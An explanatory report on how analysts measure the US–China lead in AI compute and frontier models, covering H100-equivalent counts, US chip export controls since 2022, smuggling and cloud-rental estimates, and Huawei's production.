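# Measuring the US–China lead in AI compute and frontier models

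## What an AI lead is and what the chip controls restrict

The United States and China are far ahead of every other country in artificial intelligence (AI), and the United States is ahead of China. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, partly to preserve that lead. Analysts' estimates of the lead varied widely in 2026. According to Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that the US had about 16 times China's computing power for training AI and that American models were about six and a half months ahead. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, a December 2026 essay in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, puts the lead at six to seven months. Fortune (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index had the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead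 of the best Chinese one in March.

All three numbers can be right because they measure different things. The sixteen-to-one ratio compares an ingredient of AI models, the gap in months compares when models of similar ability appeared, and the 2.7 percent gap compares how highly people rated two models' answers. Taken alone, the first would make it look as if the US had almost won, and the last as if the two countries were level.

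### Chips, training and models

An AI chip is a processor that does a huge number of multiplications and additions at once. The model behind a chatbot consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. To produce an answer, the chatbot converts the user's words to numbers and runs them through billions of these calculations.

*Compute* is processing capacity for AI. Analysts measure a chip's compute in operations per second and a training run's compute in total operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations). Nvidia's H100, the chip usually used for comparison, can perform at most about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> eight-bit operations per second. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would perform about 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 100 days. Real runs fall well short of this peak because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

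In training, a developer sets a model's parameters, first by having it predict text and then through reinforcement learning, which gives it tasks and rewards success. Inference is running the model to produce answers. *Training compute* means only the operations that go into producing the model, but the line between training and inference has blurred because reinforcement learning requires running the model constantly to generate attempts. American firms now spend more than half of their compute on such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Somala argued in *Ban the H20* in March 2025 that, for this reason, controls aimed at training hardware had left China with chips that mattered more than the US government supposed.

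Analysts add up different kinds of chips by converting them to *H100-equivalents* (H100e). A chip's H100e value is its peak arithmetic speed divided by that of the H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 estimate that follows the method of the research organization Epoch AI, compares speeds at eight-bit precision. Chinese firms bought nearly 1.5 million H20s, a weaker Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. By this method, each H20 counts as about 0.15 H100e, for a total of about 224,000.

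The main fault of H100e is that it measures arithmetic speed but leaves out memory capacity, memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can fetch data) and software. The H20 has high memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at serving users, so H100e understates what China got from it. H100e may overstate Chinese chips, since no outsider has shown that Huawei's processors reach their advertised speed.

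An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, points out that most leading Chinese developers release their best models this way. The leading American developers mostly sell access to models that stay on their own servers.

*Distillation* is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer asks the strong model many questions, records its answers and, where possible, its reasoning, and trains the weaker model to imitate them. In an example from the Hindustan Times article, the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. Distilling a competitor's model is one form of *fast-following*, which covers everything a trailing developer gains from the leader's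 outputs, methods and published results. ChinaTalk's December essay calls this "drafting", after the cyclist who saves effort by riding behind another, and includes in it efficiency gains that American labs have already proven and the purchase of the same training tasks at a lower price.

### What to count

A country's *installed stock* is all the AI chips it holds at a given date, and its *annual supply* is what it adds in one year by making, buying or smuggling them. People often confuse the two. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that about 10 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips China makes itself. The 4 percent figure compares two companies' output in a single year, so reading it as China's share of the world's chips would understate that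 share by more than half.

A chip also has a location, an owner and a user, and these can belong to three different countries. A Chinese company may rent time on Nvidia chips that a Singaporean firm owns in Malaysia. *Accessible compute* adds chips of this kind, which a country's firms rent or use remotely abroad, to its installed stock. The choice makes a large difference to China's total:

- Owned: Chinese companies had just over 5 percent of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.
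- Located: about 10 percent of the compute supplied since 2022 went to China, as above.
- Usable: ChinaTalk's April estimate of 2.8 million H100e is about 14 percent of the 20 million that it took as the world total.

These estimates also differ in date and method, so the definition does not explain the whole spread. But chips that Chinese firms used remotely made up about 1 million of ChinaTalk's 2.8 million, and a count of chips inside China would exclude them. Ownership is also a poor measure of the compute American labs use, since OpenAI's comes mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic's from Google and Amazon.

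A lead in compute can be measured as a ratio, an absolute difference, a share of the total or a delay. Suppose one country has 8 million H100e and another has 1 million. The ratio is 8 to 1, the difference is 7 million, and the second country has 11 percent of the combined total. If both double their chips, the ratio and the share stay the same while the difference grows to 14 million. The delay is the time the second country needs to get from 1 million to 8 million, which is three years if its stock doubles every year and eighteen months if it quadruples every year. The ratio can therefore stay the same while the difference widens and, if growth speeds up, the delay shrinks.

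A *compute ratio* (US compute divided by Chinese compute) is hard to interpret without knowing which compute it counts. Heffernan describes the 16 to 1 ratio as an advantage in training compute, whereas 80,000 Hours gives the same figure for "AI computing power" in general. Epoch AI's figures for where chips are located, 72 percent in the US and about 10 percent in China, imply a ratio of roughly 7 to 1.

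For models, the *time lag* is the number of months between a US model reaching a capability level and a Chinese model reaching it. It normally measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, which is a forecast. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14, on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score.

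The *score gap* is the difference in score between the best US model and the best Chinese model on one scale at one date. The 2.7 percent gap that Stanford reports is 39 points on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The percentage is close to meaningless because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the percentage even though the models hadn't changed.

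These model figures all describe the best model each country has released and don't measure how widely people use AI. According to The Next Web (2026), the US had the top-ranked model in Stanford's report but came 24th in the world in adoption of generative AI, at 28.3 percent of its population, compared with 61 percent in Singapore.

### The controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-licensing agency, runs the policy of *denial*, which means withholding advanced AI chips, chipmaking tools and related services from China.

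On October 7, 2022, BIS began to require licenses for chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia's A100 exceeded both. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had roughly the arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100 but slower connections between chips. It sold them legally to China for about a year.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that route on October 17, 2023. It replaced the connection-speed test with one based on performance density, which relates a chip's arithmetic performance to its size, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. BIS said both rounds of controls were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". Nvidia again designed a chip to comply with the new limits, the H20. In December 2024, BIS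 extended the controls to more chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need.

H20 sales stopped in April 2025, when the US government began requiring a license for that chip too. Nvidia reported no H20 sales in China in its next quarter, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. The government later approved exports only in limited quantities, according to the Institute for Progress.

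The US then loosened its controls. President Trump said on December 8, 2025 that the US would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the matching rule on January 13, 2026, in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), and it took effect two days later. BIS now reviews these license applications case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires a chip to have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is the regulator's measure of arithmetic speed, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200's TPP is about 15,800. Shipments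 of a product to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips first. The permission has not led to deliveries because the Chinese government told its AI companies to hold off buying, according to 80,000 Hours.

| Chip | H100e per chip | Sale to China under US rules |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | Legal without a license until October 2022 |
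| Nvidia H800 | 1.0 | Legal until October 2023 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | Legal until April 2025, then by license |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.0 | License, case by case since January 2026 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.5 | Barred |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | Chinese-made |

The conversions in the table follow from ChinaTalk's April estimate.

Chinese companies remained largely free to rent computing time on advanced chips throughout. The 2023 rule covered chips shipped to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not state whether that included chips whose computing time a Chinese company merely rented. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ranks of AI chip importers. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that providing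 computing capacity fell outside the export regulations.

On November 16, 2026, BIS released a rule to end this, effective November 19. Its stated aim was to ensure that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries", according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). A supplier now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center giving Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP, a threshold set out in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, or about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced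 SI chips*.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It does not yet cover data centers inside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent computing power in Virginia. It also exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose the next video on a social media app. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license, so counts of Chinese compute from late 2026 mostly reflect the situation before the rule could have much effect.

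### From chips to use

The US government cares about these chips mainly because of what they make possible. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, stresses that the controls are about AI and only secondarily about semiconductors. Companies obtain chips and use some of the chips' time to train models, which people then use.

Factors other than chips matter at every step. How much training a country can do with its chips depends on how it divides them between training and serving users, and on whether enough of them are in one cluster. A model's quality depends on the developer's methods, data and researchers as well as on training compute, and distillation can replace some of that compute. How widely the model is used depends on price, language, trust and whether its weights are free to download. Chips matter here too, because a popular model needs many of them for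 inference.

Export controls act directly only on the first link, the supply of chips and access to them. The November rule requires a license when rented computing is used to train models for Chinese companies, but it too works through the data center's hardware, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. BIS also tried to control the weights of advanced models in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but it announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. It formally withdrew the rule in November 2026. Chip controls do not stop a Chinese developer from reading an American paper or collecting answers from an American chatbot, or a company in São Paulo from downloading a Chinese model and running it on Nvidia chips.

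## Counting the AI chips each country can use

Chinese companies do not publish how many AI chips they use, and American cloud companies do not disclose how much computing power they sell to Chinese customers. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers and got no figures. Analysts therefore piece the total together from company accounts, indictments, customs records and press reports. ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimate adds up chips from four sources:

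| Source of China's chips | Median (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from abroad | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The first three rows make up China's installed stock, about 1.8 million H100e. Adding the fourth gives its accessible compute.

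The range for the total is probably too wide. It comes from adding up the low ends and the high ends of the four estimates separately, but all four are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction. If their errors are independent, a rough calculation gives a range of 2.2 to 4.0 million.

### Legal imports and Chinese-made chips

ChinaTalk is most confident in its estimate of legal imports because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. Nvidia also designed the A800, H800 and H20 for China, so nearly all of them went there. The 1.5 million H20s make up three quarters of the legally bought chips but less than half of the compute, at 224,000 H100e. The H800s add 116,000 H100e, the A100s 62,000, the A800s 38,000 and AMD's chips about 22,000. The A100 figure is the least certain because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide before October 2022. Epoch AI, whose data ChinaTalk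 uses, estimates that Chinese customers bought between 10 and 20 percent of all A100s. These figures exclude Chinese orders for the H200, which were still pending in April.

Huawei accounts for nearly four fifths of the Chinese-made compute, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs (202,000 H100e) and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs (499,000 H100e). Nine smaller makers, led by Alibaba's chip division T-Head, add about 204,000 H100e. ChinaTalk took most of these numbers from company reports, but its figures for three of the smaller makers only run to mid-2025.

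The performance of Chinese chips is less clear. ChinaTalk counts a 910C as 0.77 H100e, but Epoch AI rates Huawei's most powerful chip, the newer Ascend 950, at roughly half the performance of an H100. If the 910C were also rated at half an H100, China's total would fall by about 174,000 H100e. Epoch assumes that Huawei has sold every chip it made, and warns that this may be wrong.

### Smuggled chips

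For 2024, ChinaTalk used an estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that 140,000 chips were smuggled, with a 90 percent range of 17,500 to 780,000. ChinaTalk assumed that nearly all of these were H100s and H200s, which count as one H100e each. For 2025, it ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for every uncertain quantity many thousands of times and records the spread of the results. The median was 312,000 H100e. ChinaTalk had raised it by 30 percent, from 240,000, after news broke of a court case alleging that Supermicro executives plotted to sell Nvidia chips to China.

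Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), also from April, gives a higher median of 660,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch made two estimates using different methods, which should agree because every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China.

The diversion estimate starts from allegations in indictments and the press, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nine tenths of the H100e total. US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, about 141,000 H100e. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would equal about 111,000 H100e.

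Epoch first discounts these figures, because the prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million worth of servers to China, and Megaspeed's missing chips may not have gone there. It then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that investigators and journalists have found a quarter of the total, which is about the detection rate for tax evasion, so it multiplies by four. But Epoch considers any share from 10 to 80 percent plausible, so the multiplier could be anywhere from 1.25 to 10. The median estimate is 530,000 H100e.

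The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China's gray market by the number of chips each sells. Epoch assumed 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It added a little under a fifth of the total for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median result is 700,000 H100e. Epoch then combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because the indictments contain specific quantities.

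Epoch's and ChinaTalk's estimates differ mostly because they assume different mixes of smuggled chips. Epoch's median is 23 percent higher in number of chips (466,000 against 378,000) but 47 percent higher in H100e. Epoch assumed that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, the Nvidia generation that followed the H100 and includes the B200, while ChinaTalk assumed a smaller share. The evidence favors Epoch's assumption, since the Financial Times found in mid-2025 that the B200 was the most widely available smuggled chip, and most of Megaspeed's missing chips seem to be Blackwells. For 2024, ChinaTalk probably overestimated the computing power of the smuggled chips. CNAS thought that about a third of them were older A100s, which would make its estimate worth about 103,000 H100e, not 140,000.

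Trade records provide a check that doesn't rely on dealers or indictments. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e, and Malaysia is only one route. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, studied six months of government records and concluded that its findings "almost certainly understate" the number of diverted chips.

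Epoch's median therefore seems better, though the two ranges overlap almost completely. Using it would raise China's installed stock to about 2.0 million H100e and its accessible compute to about 3.1 million.

### Chips rented abroad

ChinaTalk calls its figure for rented chips "the mother of all uncertainties". It ran another simulation using ranges for the clusters that Chinese companies are known to use abroad, then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered ones. The most important cluster is in Johor, Malaysia, where Oracle works with ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

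Individual contracts are easier to document. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal, signed in December 2025, that gives Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider. Those chips are equivalent to about 37,500 H100e, so 27 deals of that size would reach ChinaTalk's median. Many Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved capacity for five to seven years. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have also sought restricted American technology through foreign cloud services.

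*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives an upper and a lower bound. For the upper bound, King starts with the 20 million H100e that chip companies sold worldwide between 2022 and 2025. Subtracting China's own chips and those of companies that don't run cloud services leaves 16 million. Subtracting what American AI labs use leaves 11 million, and sorting through the smaller owners reduces this to about 9 million. The lower bound is the 670,000 H100e that Chinese companies rent, according to press reports. King thinks the true number is probably close to this lower bound.

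The 9 million figure covers chips for hire, whoever rents them, so it is a poor estimate of what China rents. The better estimates are 670,000 and ChinaTalk's 1,026,000, which are fairly close given how little anyone knows. King's claim that renting could increase China's compute by over 60 percent implies a starting point of about 1.1 million H100e, roughly what Chinese companies own if smuggled chips are ignored. But measured against the installed stock of 1.8 million, 670,000 rented H100e would be an increase of 37 percent.

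Chinese labs can probably use these chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in communicating with distant data centers. The heavy traffic in a training run is between chips in the same building, so the developer's distance from them makes little difference. Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have been using data centers in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models.

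### Checking the total against demand

The day after the supply count, ChinaTalk published a second estimate by a different analyst, who had worked independently and started from what China uses its chips for. He also arrived at 2.8 million H100e. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Serving users takes about 237,000 H100e running around the clock.
2. Inference chips are busy only about 55 percent of the time, because demand drops at night and operators keep some capacity for busy periods. Dividing 237,000 by 0.55 gives 431,000.
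3. Training takes about 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training chip runs for about four months a year at 80 percent utilization, or 2,336 hours, so this requires 128,000 H100e. The running total is now about 558,000.
4. Only about 20 percent of all the chips China has bought are in use at any moment, since others are in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve. Dividing 558,000 by 0.20 gives 2.8 million.

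The inputs to the first and third steps are rough. The largest item in the 237,000 is business use of AI models, at 50,000 H100e. To estimate it, ChinaTalk started with OpenAI's disclosures about its biggest customers, added guesses for the other American companies, and assumed that Chinese businesses use about 40 percent as much as American ones. Surveillance, military and industrial systems account for another 45,000, the estimate the author is least confident in. The 300 million casual chatbot users need only about 1,000 H100e. For training, ChinaTalk took the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, added 50 percent in case DeepSeek had understated them, and scaled the result up to about twenty developers.

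But the last step matters far more than any of this because it multiplies the total by five. ChinaTalk says the share of chips in use could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 30 percent. China would have 5.6 million H100e at 10 percent and 1.9 million at 30 percent.

The calculation also seems to count idle chips twice. ChinaTalk defines the 20 percent as the share of all chips working at a given moment, but the 558,000 it divides by that share already includes idle chips from the second and third steps. The number working is 237,000 H100e for inference plus about 34,000 for training, averaged over the year. Dividing this total of 271,000 by 0.20 gives 1.4 million, half the published figure. For China to have 2.8 million H100e, only about 10 percent could be working at a given moment, which is the bottom of ChinaTalk's range.

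The agreement between the two methods is therefore weak confirmation. With the idle chips counted once, the demand-side method gives between 0.9 and 2.7 million H100e, and the supply count is slightly above that range. It would also be odd for Chinese companies to rent a million H100e abroad if nine tenths of their own chips were idle, although the rented chips are mostly better than the ones they have at home.

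A speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, a government agency, put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaFLOPS (PFLOPS, or 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second) at the end of 2025. This is hard to convert to H100e without knowing the precision of the operations, meaning how many bits each number has. A chip can do about twice as many operations per second if the numbers are half as long. An H100 does about 2 PFLOPS at 8 bits, so by this rule it does about 1 at 16 bits and 0.5 at 32 bits. The Chinese total could therefore equal about 0.8 million H100e if it was measured at 8 bits, 1.6 million at 16 bits or 3.2 million at 32 bits.

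Chinese agencies sometimes count in 32-bit operations. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives the national target for 2025 as 300,000 PFLOPS at 32-bit precision. If the official total is in 16-bit operations, it is close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China, but that could be a coincidence. The official total presumably leaves out chips rented abroad, may miss smuggled ones, and could include slower machines that ChinaTalk would not count.

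### America's chips

American chips are easier to count because a few large companies own most of them. Epoch AI's ownership data cover chips designed by Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei, a total of about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 14.2 million of these, or 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It attributes about 5 million to Google alone, mostly TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs for itself.

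Through 2025, Google and Amazon kept the chips they designed, so those are easy to assign. Nvidia's are harder because it often sells through server manufacturers and rarely names the final buyer. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements that its biggest cloud customers account for about half of its data center revenue. It divides this among the companies using analysts' estimates, such as 21 percent of the revenue for Microsoft, and compares the results with each company's capital spending. Epoch raised Meta's share from 11 to 13 percent for 2025 because the lower figure would have meant that Meta was spending a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia chips during an AI building boom.

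The final correction accounts for bulk discounts. If large buyers make up a share *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, each dollar they spend buys (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*) times as many chips as the average dollar. With *h* at one half and *d* between 5 and 10 percent, the correction raises their chip count by 3 to 6 percent.

Two other American companies have large stocks. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, had about 0.85 million H100e, and Elon Musk's xAI had about 0.55 million. We can check CoreWeave's number against its power supply, which was 850 megawatts (MW) at the end of 2025. If CoreWeave ran as many chips per MW as OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, which has about 864 H100e per MW, it would have had about 734,000 H100e in operation. Epoch separately estimates that 781,000 were working. The rest of the 0.85 million were awaiting installation.

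This brings the American total to 15.6 million H100e. This total is a minimum because Epoch doesn't have a full breakdown of who owns the remaining Nvidia chips. Some belong to other American companies, including 120,000 H100e at Tesla, and others to cloud companies in countries such as Canada, France and Singapore.

The American figures mostly measure purchases, and a chip can take weeks or months to get from Nvidia to a working data center. Nvidia shipped almost three times as much compute in 2025 as in 2024, so a good part of the compute American companies owned at the end of 2025 was probably not yet running.

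### From 16 to 1 down to 5 to 1

The compute ratio depends on which country's total includes the roughly one million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad. For simplicity, the table's rows on rented chips are calculated as if American companies owned all of them, although some belong to others, such as Tencent's Japanese supplier.

| What the ratio counts | US | China | Ratio | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
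| Chips owned, without smuggled chips or smaller Chinese makers | 15.6m | just over 1m | about 15 to 1 | End of 2025 |
| All chips in China; rented chips count for the US | 15.6m | 1.8m | 8.6 to 1 | End of 2025 |
| All chips in China; rented chips count for neither | 14.6m | 1.8m | 8.0 to 1 | End of 2025 |
| All chips in China; rented chips count for China | 14.6m | 2.8m | 5.1 to 1 | End of 2025 |
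| Where chips ended up since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | 7 to 1 | October 2026 |
| Computing power in large clusters | 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 | 2025–26 |

The first four rows combine estimates from Epoch AI and ChinaTalk. The fifth row comes from Epoch AI, and its date is when Epoch published the shares. The last row comes from *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026) by the Japanese bank MUFG, which credits Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve.

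The fourth row is the most relevant to what Chinese developers can do, because a lab can train models on rented chips as well as on its own. The second row is better for judging what China would have left if the US cut off all foreign rentals. Uncertainty about China's total affects the ratio about as much as the choice between these two rows. The fourth row's ratio would be about 9 to 1 at one end of ChinaTalk's ranges and about 3 to 1 at the other.

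The often-quoted ratio of 16 to 1 is close to the one in the first row. King says the main American cloud providers hold around 16 million H100e, or 80 percent of the world total, and Epoch puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent. Dividing 80 by 5 gives 16. The Institute for Progress, to which Heffernan attributes the ratio, may have calculated it differently. But if it used these shares, it is a mistake to call the ratio an advantage in training compute, because it would include every American chip used to answer chatbot questions or rank advertisements. It would also count the chips that Chinese companies rent from American ones as American, and leave out China's smuggled chips and everything from Chinese makers other than Huawei.

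Other published ratios vary for similar reasons. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts the ratio of US to Chinese processor stocks, weighted by effectiveness, at roughly 10 to 1. King projects that in 2026 Chinese companies will own less than 5 percent as much compute as the United States, a ratio of more than 20 to 1. Epoch's 5 percent, by contrast, is a share of the world total.

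Analysts produce the cluster figures differently, by identifying large data centers one at a time. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, uses satellite images and a model of the cooling equipment to estimate the compute at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. The estimate is about 81,000 H100e on 170 MW of power, a little over half as much compute per MW as in Abilene. This method misses chips in small or undiscovered data centers. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that its Chinese cluster data include only verified systems and should be read as lower bounds.

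These differences would matter if Congress tried to write a ratio into law. In December 2025 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, proposed capping China's total AI compute at 10 percent of America's, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. China's compute was about 7 percent of America's in the first row of the table, 12 percent in the second and almost 20 percent in the fourth, so it could have been below the cap or almost double it. Moolenaar's later bill, the SCALE Act, dropped the cap and tied exports to the performance of the chips China can make itself.

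### Where H100e misleads

H100e is still a better measure of compute than the number of chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued on a podcast that China already has enough compute for leading AI models, because it makes 60 percent of the world's mainstream chips and can connect as many as it needs. But mainstream chips include those in cars and washing machines, as ChinaTalk pointed out in reply. A B200 can do roughly 20,000 times as many operations per second as a typical car chip.

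Two countries with the same H100e total can still have very different capabilities, partly because H100e compares chips at eight-bit precision. Blackwells can also calculate with four-bit numbers, which is about twice as fast, but the H100 generation cannot. Developers have begun to train models with four-bit numbers, and for that work a B200 is worth about five H100s instead of 2.5. H100e therefore understates the lead of a country with many Blackwells.

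Connections between chips also matter, because thousands of chips in a large training run must constantly exchange results, and this is much slower than reading data from a chip's own memory. Eight B200s can read a total of 64 terabytes per second from memory but exchange only 14.4 with one another. A country with weaker chips needs more of them to reach the same total, and they spend more of their time waiting. In a ChinaTalk example, two countries have 2 million H100e each, one with 1.55 million chips and the other with about 7 million. The second would be slower at both training and inference, and a very large training run there might fail because updates to the model would arrive out of sync.

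ChinaTalk's argument about memory bandwidth is less convincing. To write each word of an answer, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. ChinaTalk notes that Huawei's 910C can fetch only 3.2 terabytes per second, compared with 8 for the B200. But a B200 also counts as more than three times as many H100e as a 910C. Per H100e, the 910C has about 4.2 terabytes per second and the B200 has 3.2. So a Chinese fleet of 910Cs would have more memory bandwidth, on paper, than an American fleet of B200s with the same H100e total.

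H100e also doesn't measure whether chips work. ChinaTalk's supply count doesn't subtract chips that have burned out. Nvidia would not repair a cluster of smuggled chips, and it is unclear how well other engineers could. ChinaTalk also considers the quality of Huawei's chips and software an open question.

The H20 changes the result most. Its low H100e value is reasonable for training, but the chip is much stronger at inference. Counting each of China's 1.5 million H20s as one H100 for inference would add about 1.3 million H100e. China's installed stock would rise from 1.8 million to 3.1 million H100e, and the ratio in the second row of the table would fall from 8.6:1 to about 5:1. This adjustment is rough, because a proper count of inference capacity would also have to revalue the American chips.

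## Estimating how the chip gap changes each year

A count of the chips each country holds goes out of date within months. The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100e in 2026. If so, more than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2026 will be less than a year old, and each country's share will depend more on the chips it gets that year than on those it already had.

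A country's share of the world's chips at the end of a year is a weighted average of its shares of the old stock and the new chips. If the world's stock grows by a fraction *g* in a year, a country that held a share *s* of the old stock and gets a share *a* of the new chips ends the year with (*s* + *ga*)/(1 + *g*) of the total. When *g* is 1.2, roughly what the figures above imply, the new chips have a weight of 55 percent. After two such years, the original stock has a weight of about a fifth. The formula ignores chips that break down.

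Analysts estimate annual supply by multiplying the number of chips by the H100e of each. An AI chip needs processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic), memory, and a package that joins them, and whichever runs out first limits the number of chips. A company with enough dies for 3 million chips but enough memory for 300,000 can make only 300,000.

### Huawei and Nvidia in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. The Ascends average about 0.6 H100e each and the Nvidia chips about 3.9. Huawei's output therefore comes to 880,000 H100e, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty ranges, Huawei's output is only 6 percent of Nvidia's.

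Epoch estimated the 1.5 million figure from how much memory Huawei can get. The last column below multiplies Epoch's unit estimates by its chip ratings.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | 120,000 |
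| Ascend 950DT | High-bandwidth memory smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The older 910C counts for more than the newer 950s because its dies are much larger. Many of the 910C's dies came from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's chips. Huawei now depends mainly on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, and probably chose smaller dies because they are less likely to have defects.

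High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the scarcest input. It consists of stacked memory dies placed right beside the processor so that data can move very quickly. Processor dies are easier for China to make. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its capacity for them. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) gives a less favorable view of Chinese manufacturing, citing reports that only 5 to 20 percent of Ascend chips were usable. But it also puts China further behind in memory than in processors in 2025, with almost no HBM production.

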